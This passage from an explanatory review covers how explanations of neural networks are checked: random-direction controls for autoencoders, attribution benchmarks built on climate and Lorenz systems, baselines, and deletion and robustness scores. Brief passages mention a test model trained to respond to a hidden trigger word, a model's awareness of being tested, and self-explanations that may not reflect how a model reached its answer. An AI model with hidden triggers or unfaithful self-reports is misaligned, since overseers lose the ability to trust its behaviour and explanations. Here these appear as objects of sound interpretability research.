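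| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These autoencoders could still learn something, because the rest of each one trained normally and, in one version, the random directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. But in a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation. Good scores on real models are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

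Some researchers now apply this control to their own results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a language model has had further training on example answers. Random directions detected this equally well. The paper concludes that the effect is real but is not evidence about the autoencoder's features, and notes that it tested only one random set.

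### When several explanations fit

An explanation can beat every null model even when other explanations fit just as well. A question is identifiable if the available data could single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

If you switch off B, the network still works, which suggests that A produces the output, but the network also works if you switch off A instead. The explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all reproduce the output perfectly, so collecting more inputs and outputs doesn't help to choose between them. A preference for simple explanations eliminates "both", which is the true description of the network, and leaves the other two tied.

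A different experiment separates the explanations. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which "B alone" fails to predict. Doing the same to B rules out "A alone". In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers report all the explanations that fit until someone finds those interventions.

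According to the paper, most fixes for these faults so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical controls that people have reinvented case by case. This answers the possible objection that the faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand. It also accepts that researchers can still pick a question that favours their explanation, as long as they report the choice.

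### Random genes that predict cancer

Cancer researchers had the same problem with gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity marks a biological process. They would find a process in mice or cultured cells, show that its signature predicted how long patients lived, and conclude that the process mattered in human cancer.

*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested signatures with no plausible link to cancer. One came from people who had laughed after a meal and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients. The paper also compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Only 18 did better than at least 95% of the random sets, and 11 did worse than the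 typical random set.

The main reason is that tumours differ in how fast their cells divide, which affects both survival and the activity of many genes. In these patients, 58% of the measured genes correlated with an index of cell division, so almost any large set of genes reflects the rate of division. Most of the associations nearly disappeared after Venet and colleagues adjusted for the index, but removing the known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough to achieve this. The original p-values were correct, but they came from testing each signature against no association, when the relevant comparison was with random genes.

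*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, objects that the unrelated signatures had modest effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients, when a genuine signature should work in several. The objection is fair for the laughter and mouse signatures, but the comparison of the 47 published signatures gave a similar result in a second group, where about 30% of them beat the best 5% of random sets. Replication doesn't remove the problem anyway, because the speed of cell division varies between patients in every group.

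Random genes can perform differently in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a test of more than 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted outcome in all three groups of patients, and none of these predicted it in a fourth. Researchers therefore have to measure how well random genes predict outcome in each disease. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that negative controls are still often missing from work that applies AI to biology.

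### Explanations in words

A fluent sentence can be even easier to believe than a heatmap. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have developed natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's internal state in English. One copy of the model receives the numbers that make up the state and writes a short description. A second copy predicts the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate predictions, and the predictions capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original numbers.

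Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reward checks whether a description picks out the right state, not whether it is true. Suppose a description links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first part to rebuild the state's numbers. Replacing the second part with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording shifts the rebuilt numbers. They conclude that a check must be able to refute the explanation, for example by altering the state and seeing whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

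Their argument is mostly conceptual. The developers did remove single claims from descriptions, and removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones. Removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, which suggests that relevance to the text counts as well as truth. But these trends were noisy and covered only claims about the text. Nobody has measured how often a false claim about a state's purpose scores as well as a true one.

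The developers don't rely on the score alone either. When a description indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the numbers from the edited description and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Such checks are harder for the claims that matter most to safety, such as the claim that a model believes it is being tested. Making the test more realistic changes the descriptions as expected, but this would also happen if the model's state only tracked how artificial the prompt looked.

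Language models will also explain their own answers when asked. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls these self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, because a model writes them by the same process as its answers and has no separate access to how it reached those answers. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which a model's answer often stayed the same after researchers cut short its written reasoning or inserted errors into it.

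People can also explain choices they never made. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. This experiment is close to a null model for human explanations, and the researchers could tell that the explanations were wrong because they had recorded the real choice.

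The usual way to check a self-explanation is to delete the words it cites and see whether the model's answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model's answer may also change between runs or when a comma is deleted, and that the model may keep reporting a sentiment after every word expressing it is gone. Repeating the runs and deleting irrelevant words for comparison would help with the first two problems. The third, as the researchers acknowledge, may simply mean that the explanation was wrong.

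They would also judge self-explanations by whether the explanations help people act well, and would treat them as arguments for a person to weigh. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness still needs testing, except perhaps where a person can check the argument independently of the model. A doctor can check a model's case for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, but a climatologist who asks which waters the Seattle network used can check the answer only against the network.

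## Test problems built so that the right explanation is known

Nobody can look up which waters the Seattle network relied on, but a researcher can write a formula, train a network to reproduce it, and compare explanations of that network with the formula. An attribution benchmark is an artificial data set built from such a formula, so its designer knows each feature's true contribution.

### A climate made from a formula

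Mamalakis and colleagues designed their benchmark to resemble the prediction of a region's climate from the ocean:

1. They generated a million random maps of sea surface temperature. Each map has 458 points, and each point holds a departure from the usual temperature. The correlations between points come from real monthly observations, so neighbouring waters tend to be warm together.
2. They gave every point its own function and defined the output as the sum, F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).
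3. They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and their outputs.
4. They explained the network's predictions for the other 100,000 maps and measured how closely each heatmap correlated with the true contributions.

Each function consists of six straight segments and passes through the origin, so water at its usual temperature contributes nothing. The slopes are random but similar at neighbouring points. Since the slope changes from segment to segment, water that is warmer than usual can have a stronger effect than water that is colder than usual by the same amount, as happens with El Niño and La Niña. The output is the sum of these functions, so the contribution of point *i* is Cᵢ(xᵢ), however nonlinear the functions are.

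The formula can be used to check explanations of the network only if the network has learned it. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore used a large set of maps, equivalent to more than 80,000 years of monthly observations. On the test maps, the network accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output (R²). A linear model accounted for only 65%, so a weighted sum could not have solved the problem.

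| Method | Score for each point | Average correlation with the true contributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Slope of the output at the current temperature | About 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | The same slope, averaged over noisy copies of the map | About 0 |
| Input × Gradient | Slope times the temperature departure | About 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope on the way from a reference map, times the distance | About 0.8 |
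| Occlusion | Fall in the output when the point is set to zero | About 0.8 |
| Relevance propagation, z rule | Credit passed backwards, both positive and negative | About 0.8 |

The four methods at 0.8 all in effect multiply the input by some version of the slope, so they don't count as four independent confirmations. In a network like this one, Input × Gradient and the z rule are mathematically equivalent.

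Relevance propagation did worse with the rule that counts only positive contributions, which the Seattle study used for every step but the last. This rule is supposed to leave out evidence against the answer, but in one of the benchmark's test maps, the heatmap showed the whole Atlantic raising the output when it actually lowered it.

For example, suppose that one unit computes A = x₁ + x₂, another computes B = x₁, and the output is A − 3B. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, the output is 3. Here x₂ contributes 5 and x₁ contributes −2, because x₁ adds 1 through A and subtracts 3 through B. The rule ignores B, because B lowers the output, and divides the 3 between x₁ and x₂ in proportion to their contributions to A. So x₁ scores +0.5, even though its overall contribution is negative.

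The problem did not appear when Mamalakis and colleagues applied the rule to a linear model, where each input has only one route to the output. They suspect that it becomes more likely as models grow more complex. The Seattle network was small, so its heatmap may have suffered less, but a viewer could not have seen the error, because a heatmap made with this rule shows every region with the same sign.

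### Slope and contribution

The gradient can be correct and still score about zero, because it measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, not how much the input contributes to the output. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that, at a single point, C(x) = 0.5x and the water is one degree colder than usual that month, so x = −1. The slope is 0.5, so warming the water slightly would raise the output. The contribution is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so the cold water is lowering the output.

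On these maps, departures from the usual temperature are negative as often as positive, so the slope and the contribution tend to agree in sign at only about half the points. The correlation over the whole map is therefore near zero, even for a perfectly accurate gradient.

Slopes measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, whereas attribution methods try to measure contributions. If the output is a temperature in Seattle, a sensitivity is in degrees in Seattle per degree in the ocean, and a contribution is in degrees in Seattle. A forecaster needs the contributions to find out why this month's forecast is warm, but needs the sensitivities to decide where to place extra ocean buoys, because an error in the measured temperature affects the forecast most where the slope is steep. Maps of the two can look equally sensible, and the colours alone don't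 show which quantity a map represents.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and attribution with the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) when both inputs are zero. The output is 1. It is sensitive only to x₁, because a small change in x₂ hardly alters it. But sin(x₁) is 0 and cos(x₂) is 1, so they attribute the whole output to x₂.

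### Compared with what?

That attribution to x₂ depends on an unstated baseline, the reference input against which any contribution is measured. The cosine term supplies the whole output, but relative to a baseline where x₂ is zero, x₂ contributes nothing because its value is still zero.

Even a linear model needs a baseline to define each feature's contribution. If feature *i* has weight wᵢ and baseline bᵢ, its contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Suppose water temperature has a weight of 0.5 and the water is one degree colder than usual. Temperature then contributes −0.5 compared with a normal month, but +0.5 compared with a month when the water was two degrees colder than usual.

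In *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff show how much this matters on a realistic task. They used 80 runs of one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100, with the same greenhouse gases but different random variations in weather. Their network receives one run's temperature map for a year and estimates the global temperature averaged over all 80 runs. Given one run's map for 2022, it estimated 15.4°C. They explained this estimate relative to each of four baselines.

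| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the heatmap is strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N, and part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | The North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
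| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |

How important the Himalayas are depends on the baseline. They are important for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not for explaining why the planet isn't at freezing point. Integrated Gradients and a version of Shapley values gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, so on this task changing the baseline made far more difference than changing the method. Mamalakis and colleagues think the two methods agreed partly because the task was nearly linear.

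Many methods implicitly set the baseline to zero. The 2022 paper shows the consequences with a second benchmark, in which a network predicts whether the circles or the squares in an image cover more area. Pixels inside the shapes have the value 1 and background pixels have 0. After training the network, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. This is like switching a data set from kelvin to degrees Celsius. The insides of the shapes now had the value 0, so Input × Gradient assigned them no importance. It highlighted only their outlines, as did Integrated Gradients and most versions of relevance propagation.

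Sarpong and Commey cite a finding that, for the same model and input, switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline can reverse the sign of most features' attributions. They count this as a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct attribution. Much climate research is at fault by that standard, because Mamalakis and colleagues found that papers in the field typically did not discuss the baseline.

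The ocean benchmark uses a zero baseline too. The choice is reasonable there because zero means water at its usual temperature, but it also suits Input × Gradient and the z rule, which have that baseline built in.

### Answers derived from the laws of motion

A sum of separate functions leaves out something that real climates have, which is interaction between variables. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a system that includes it. The Lorenz-63 system is a much simplified model of convection in a fluid, published by Edward Lorenz in 1963:

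dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Two of the equations multiply variables together. The system is chaotic, so small differences in the starting point can grow into large ones. Its path winds around two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and crosses between them through a narrow corridor. A tiny change in position within the corridor can determine which lobe the path enters next, while the same change well inside a lobe usually has little effect.

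Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the three variables 0.25 time units ahead. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999.

The reference explanations were calculated from the equations, without using the network. The equations determine exactly how a small change in each variable now would alter each variable later. This gives nine slopes for every starting point, which serve as the reference for the gradient method. Weighting the slopes by the current state gives a reference for Input × Gradient and relevance propagation, and accumulating them along a path from a baseline gives one for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

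Each family of methods matched its own reference best. Leaving aside the positive-only rule, the sizes of the scores in the two attribution families correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's. Agreement in sign differed less between the references, at 0.90 to 1.00 with the matching one and 0.65 to 0.76 with the other. A researcher who tested Integrated Gradients against the reference for Input × Gradient would therefore have mistaken a good method for a poor one.

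They also compared the accuracy of the explanations with that of the forecasts. For each starting point, they calculated how unevenly the equations stretch small changes in different directions, as the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. This ratio is high in the corridor and low in much of the lobes. As it rose, the explanation's error fell for six of the seven methods (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80), while the forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23). So the explanations tended to depart most from the physics in the stable regions, where the forecasts were best.

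Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how errors grow. In the stable regions, errors don't grow quickly, so a network can get the slopes wrong and still forecast well. In the corridor, a network with the wrong slopes would soon make large errors, so training has more to correct.

The gradient method computes the network's slopes exactly, so any gap between them and the slopes from the equations must come from the network. The explanation therefore described the network correctly, but the network's slopes were wrong even though its forecasts had an R² of 0.9999. A scientist who used the heatmap to infer the physics would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

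The result needs some caution because the link between forecast error and stretching is weak, and the study relates each kind of error to stretching without comparing the two directly. The measure of explanation error may also exaggerate the trend. It compares the overall pattern of nine numbers, so a mistake of a given size affects the measure less where the true slopes are large, as they tend to be in the corridor.

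Nobody has exact equations for the real atmosphere, but conventional weather models come with programs that calculate their slopes. Higgs and colleagues describe two comparisons that use these slopes as approximate references. Baño-Medina and colleagues found that the strengthening of the storm Xynthia depended on the same narrow band of moist air in both an AI model and a physics-based model. Tian and colleagues found that another AI model, GraphCast, overestimated the effects of moisture by a factor of about ten.

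### Networks with known workings

Even at 99%, the ocean network did not exactly match the formula it had learned, so the blame problem that Akhavan Rahnama described remains. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by setting most of their networks' weights by hand. They give each network one simple behaviour, much as programmers write a separate small test for each function of a program.

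One of these behaviours is cancellation. A normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at lower risk, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. When one feature cancels another in the hand-built network, the slope can fall to zero, and slope-based methods then give no credit to either feature. Integrated Gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on this test, compared with 0.055 for a sampling version of Shapley values.

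On a network trained for the same task, however, Integrated Gradients had an error of only 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes vanish. Researchers can be certain of the mechanism in a hand-built network, but a method may look worse there than it would on the networks people actually use.

Another test exposed a fault in a popular software library. Some features in this network have no effect on the prediction, so a good method should give them no credit. DeepLIFT should have passed easily, but the library's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place. Moving the step to where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended reduced the error to zero. Someone looking at the library's heatmaps could not have known that the method was misprogrammed.

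The package also includes a language model trained to give one fixed response whenever a certain word appears in the prompt. In the version that did this most reliably, deleting words one at a time gave the trigger word all the credit, but Integrated Gradients gave it only 4%.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the answer key from the trained network itself. They start from artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. To find out how much the wings matter, they remove the wings and record how far the network's output changes:

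importance of part *S* = f(x) − f(x without *S*)

The training images for this kind of test include birds with missing parts, so the network was trained on wingless birds too. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to silhouettes, time series that trace a bird's outline, and tables. Their time-series model had a precision of only 64%, but the answer key is still valid because it describes what the model does, not what it should do.

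For tables, they lower one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range. The resulting key measures sensitivity, but they use it to grade several attribution methods. Their test formula adds 0.5 sin(πx₁/2), 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) and 0.125 sin(πx₃/2), and the class depends on whether the total exceeds 0.6. If x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0.5, then x₁ contributes 0.5 to the total and x₃ contributes about 0.09. But the sine curve is almost flat near its peak, so lowering x₁ by one step changes the total by about 0.00006, while lowering x₃ changes it by about 0.0014. A key based on these changes ranks x₃ far above x₁. An attribution method designed to measure contributions to the total would correctly rank x₁ above x₃, but it would score worse against this key.

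### Inputs that interact or move together

When features interact, a feature's true contribution may not be a single number, even when everyone can read the formula. Suppose a credit score equals salary for young clients and three times salary for old ones, and the baseline is a young client with no salary. An old client with a salary of 2 scores 6, while the baseline scores 0. Removing the salary lowers the score by 6, and making the client young lowers it by 4. These effects add up to 10, but the difference to be explained is only 6. Shapley values average each feature's effect over both orders of adding the features, which gives 4 to salary and 2 to age. Someone else might credit salary with all 6, on the view that age only sets the weight on salary.

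A benchmark's designer must choose one of these conventions. On XAI-Units' test of interactions, which uses a hand-built network, Integrated Gradients had no error and the sampling version of Shapley values had an error of 0.073. The difference may reflect the convention behind the answer key more than the quality of the methods, because Lee and colleagues derived their keys by removing features rather than by averaging over feature orders.

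Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If two neighbouring points on a map always have nearly the same temperature, a network can rely on either one, or on both, and predict equally well. Suppose the formula is x₁ + x₂ and the network has learned 2x₁. Its predictions are almost perfect. A correct explanation of the network assigns x₂ no importance, but it is marked wrong because the answer key is based on the formula. The ocean maps contain realistic correlations of this kind, which may partly explain why even the best methods scored only about 0.8.

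Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, raise a general objection to scoring explanations of different models against the same answer key. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means. One reason to explain such models is to choose between them, for instance to avoid one that relies on race or sex. If the explanation of every model has to match the same key, the best-scoring method is one that explains them all alike and hides their differences.

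The worked example is less damaging than the general argument because it shows a weakness of coarse scores. One linear model weights two features 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them 0.5 and 0.3. Common scores check only whether an explanation puts the features in the right order and gives them the right signs, so any given explanation gets the same mark for both models. A score that compared sizes would pick up the difference, since the first feature is 2.3 times as important as the second in one model and 1.7 times in the other.

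The objection is stronger when the key doesn't depend on the model. Rawal and colleagues cite photograph tests that give high scores for highlighting the object. The objection also applies to the ocean benchmark, where every network would be scored against the same key. It doesn't apply to hand-built networks or to keys that come from removing parts, because those keys change with the model. Rawal and colleagues propose a score that needs no key.

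A climatologist may accept an answer key that ignores differences between networks, because the aim is to learn about the ocean rather than about any one network. But outside a benchmark there is no answer key, and the climatologist has only the networks. If several equally accurate ones give different heatmaps, the data may not be enough to show which waters matter, and publishing only one network's heatmap would hide this. Training several networks and comparing their heatmaps is an easy precaution. Scoring whole regions instead of single grid boxes can also help, because networks that rely on different boxes may still rely on the same region.

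### What a failure proves and what a success does not

A single failure refutes the claim that a method always reports contributions correctly, provided that the network has learned the formula, the key matches the question and the software works. The gradient's score near zero on the ocean maps doesn't refute the claim, because the key was for a different question. DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 doesn't either, because it came from a programming mistake.

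The evidence that the positive-only rule fails is much stronger. The rule failed throughout the 100,000 ocean maps, and its formula explains why. In the test with circles and squares, it gave both shapes the same sign, although they push the decision in opposite directions. In two example images from that test, its heatmaps correlated with the ground truth at only 0.1 to 0.2. On the Lorenz system, it also agreed less with Input × Gradient than the other relevance rules did.

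A method's success on one problem is harder to generalize to others. Input × Gradient did as well as any method on the ocean maps, with a correlation of about 0.8, but reached only 0.5 to 0.6 on the same two images of circles and squares, where a combination of two relevance rules did best, at 0.8 to 0.9. When Mamalakis and colleagues then explained a deeper network that counts atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps, the heatmaps from Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients were too noisy to interpret. They conclude that no method is best for every task and network, and recommend using several while keeping the known weaknesses of each in mind.

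Real climate networks are also much less accurate than the ones in these benchmarks. Mamalakis and colleagues also applied Input × Gradient to their linear model, and the heatmaps correlated with the true contributions at only about 0.55. For a linear model with a zero baseline, the method gives each input's exact contribution to the model's output, so the shortfall came entirely from what the model had failed to learn. That model had an R² of 65%, while the network for European winters, with its correlation of 0.50, has an R² of only about 25%. Even a flawless explanation of such a network could misrepresent what drives the winters.

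Researchers can narrow this gap by building a benchmark that resembles their own study. For the Seattle network, the benchmark would use the same grid and small network, only as many artificial months as the study had real ones, and enough noise in the output to make the task as hard as the real one. The result would show how far to trust a heatmap from a study of that size, if the ocean affects Seattle roughly as the formula assumes.

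## Scores that need no known answer

A benchmark that resembles the Seattle study still can't show whether the Seattle heatmap itself is correct. To assess that heatmap, researchers compute scores from the network, the input and the heatmap, and check for properties a correct explanation should have. Dembinsky and colleagues identified 362 publications that introduce or use such scores and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Most of the scores meant to measure correctness are computed by changing the input and recording the effect on the output.

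### Removing what the heatmap highlights

The best-known of these is the deletion score:

1. Rank the grid boxes from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap.
2. Replace the brightest 1% with a neutral value, such as the usual temperature, and run the network again.
3. Replace the next 1%, and so on, and average the outputs along the way.

If the heatmap picked out the right boxes, the output should collapse early, so a low average is good. The insertion score starts from a blank map and restores the brightest boxes first, so a high average is good.

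Suppose three features contribute 5, 3 and 1 to an output of 9. Removing them in order from largest contribution to smallest leaves 4, then 1, then 0, an average of 1.7. Removing them in the reverse order leaves 8, then 5, then 0, an average of 4.3. The average depends only on the order, so an explanation that scored the features 100, 2 and 1 would do as well as the true one.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes eight scores of this general type. Four of them are below. In these, *s* is the network's output for the answer being explained, *R* is the set of highlighted features, and φⱼ is the score the explanation gives feature *j*.

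| Score | Formula | Good if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | High |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(R alone) | Low |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation, over random sets of features, between the sum of their φⱼ and the fall in *s* when they are removed | High |
| Infidelity | Average of (Σ φⱼIⱼ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random disturbances I | Low |

The last two use the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so they would catch the 100.

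These scores can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a network's output is 0.9. Two neighbouring Pacific boxes, A and B, carry the same signal, and either alone can supply 0.6 of the output. An Atlantic box, C, supplies the other 0.3. If an explanation highlights only A, keeping A alone leaves 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.3. Removing A changes nothing, because B still supplies the 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0. An explanation that highlights only C has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Sufficiency, where lower is better, therefore favours A, while comprehensiveness, where higher is better, favours C. *Navigating Disagreement* proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can all reverse one another's rankings in this way.

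### Inputs the network has never seen

If we set the El Niño region to its usual temperature and leave the rest of the Pacific in its El Niño state, we get an ocean that may never have existed. The training data contained no such month, so if the network's forecast changes, the reason may be that the region mattered or that the map was unlike the training data.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran a deletion test on a photograph classifier, once with Grad-CAM heatmaps and once with random numbers in place of a heatmap. The classifier's performance fell faster with the random numbers. A likely reason is that random masking speckles the whole picture at once, while Grad-CAM's masking leaves everything outside one region intact. Taken at face value, however, the result would mean that random numbers explain the classifier better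 than Grad-CAM does.

The choice of neutral value matters too. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 explanation methods on one image classifier and more than 2,000 photographs. They changed only what replaced the deleted pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially. They also proved that this can happen in a linear model. Suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first, as it does under Input × Gradient. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes on average by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first, as it does under the gradient.

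Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, because the procedure starts from a blank image. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. They suspect that insertion mainly measures how quickly a method makes the image resemble the training data.

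None of the replacements the paper tested was good at both removing information and keeping the image realistic. Even blank images often led the classifier to a confident answer. Filling the gap with a realistic guess from an image generator doesn't solve the problem either. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, the generator will replace the deleted snow with more snow. The paper proposes using an image computed separately for each network so that the network's last internal layer receives zeros. This gave a better compromise than the alternatives, but scores are harder to compare across networks when each uses a different blank image.

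### Retraining after removal

One way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is a method called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the highlighted features from the data, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. The new network was trained on data with the same gaps, so unfamiliarity alone should no longer lower its accuracy. Wang and Wang point out that this requires a new network every time the number of deleted features changes. Comparing nine methods at ten levels of deletion would take 90 networks, which is easy for a model as small as the Seattle one but would take a great deal of computing for a large one.

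Retraining makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose the original network used box A and ignored box B, which carries the same information. A correct heatmap highlights A. Once A is removed, the new network learns to use B and forecasts just as well, so the correct heatmap appears to have highlighted something unimportant. Retraining measures whether the data still contain the information, which may be what a climatologist wants to know, but it no longer tests the network that produced the forecast.

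### Stability and concentration

Robustness scores check whether an explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. A common one adds small disturbances δ to the input and takes the worst case of

‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

A low value is good. Another version averages the change in the explanation over many disturbances instead.

A correct explanation can score badly on robustness. The functions in the ocean benchmark of Mamalakis and colleagues change slope from one segment to the next. Suppose a network has learned one with a slope of 0.5 for water colder than usual and 2 for water warmer than usual. If the temperature rises from 0.01 degrees below the usual value to 0.01 above it, the gradient jumps from 0.5 to 2, and the robustness ratio is 1.5/0.02 = 75. Input × Gradient goes from −0.005 to 0.02, a ratio of 1.25. Both methods describe the network exactly, yet the gradient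 appears 60 times less robust.

Complexity scores reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, on the reasoning that people find these easier to read. One of them treats each feature's share of the total, pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|, as a probability and computes the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is zero if one box has all the credit, and it reaches its maximum, ln 4,050 ≈ 8.3 for the Seattle map, if every box has the same share. An alternative is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Neither measures correctness, because the correct heatmap is complicated if half the Pacific really does influence the forecast.

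### Dating a map by decade

Bommer and colleagues computed ten such scores on a climate task devised by Labe and Barnes, in which a network predicts the decade of a world map showing one year's average air temperature. The maps come from 40 runs of one climate model, cover the years 1920 to 2080, and have 13,680 grid boxes each. The task is possible because the planet warms over this period. Bommer and colleagues trained two networks. One was a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit in the first layer takes the whole map as input. The other was a convolutional network, which processes the map in small patches. The two were about equally accurate, so differences in accuracy can't account for differences in their explanation scores.

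The ten scores have different scales, and for some of them low is good. Bommer and colleagues therefore converted each into a skill, a measure borrowed from weather forecasting:

skill = (score − score of a random explanation) / (perfect score − score of a random explanation)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than a heatmap of random numbers, and a negative skill is worse than random. This avoids the problem in Wang and Wang's example, because a method scores above 0 only if it beats random numbers. The perceptron's averages, over 50 maps that it had dated correctly, showed a pattern.

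| Property | Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation (z rule) | The gradient and three noise-averaged versions of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Faithfulness (two deletion-type scores) | Best of all methods, up to 0.6 | Lower, and negative on one of the two scores |
| Concentration (Gini index) | Somewhat better | Somewhat worse |
| Change in the heatmap when the network's weights are randomised | Worse | Better |

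The methods that did best on faithfulness did worse on randomisation, and vice versa. The same trade-off appeared with the convolutional network, but the results for robustness, concentration and location depended on the network.

Both halves of the trade-off probably arise because the methods in the first column multiply by the input. They therefore report contributions, and Bommer and colleagues point out that faithfulness scores assess contributions rather than slopes. The input does not change when the weights are randomised, so the old and new heatmaps look alike. The result is better evidence of what the two groups of methods compute than of which group is more accurate.

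All methods had low skill on entropy. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to noisy climate data, but the logarithm in the entropy formula must also contribute. A heatmap with credit spread evenly over a tenth of the boxes and none in the rest would have a skill of only about 0.23 on entropy, compared with 0.85 on the Gini index, which is supposed to measure the same property.

The study also scored location, which is how many of the brightest boxes lie in a region chosen beforehand. The region was the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised feature of climate change. No method had a skill above 0.33 there. Bommer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked the wrong region, or one of the wrong size. That is reasonable, but it means that a low score didn't count against any of the methods. They then chose the z rule and read its heatmap for 2068 as showing that the network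 depends heavily on the North Atlantic. That can be true if the patch is one of many bright areas, but the location scores give it little support.

Location scores measure plausibility, and Wang and Wang show how badly they can mislead. They took a linear classifier of handwritten digits and added the same large amount to every digit's score through the top left corner pixel. The classifier's decisions didn't change, and its accuracy stayed at 79.5%. The explanations were exact both before and after the change, but the share whose brightest pixel lay on the digit fell from 100% to 0% because the corner was now the largest contributor to every score.

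Bommer and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which properties their task needs, compute skills for several methods, and then choose. They would still run a slope-based method alongside the z rule. That seems right, because the slope-based method answers a different question.

### AXE: predicting the model from its neighbours

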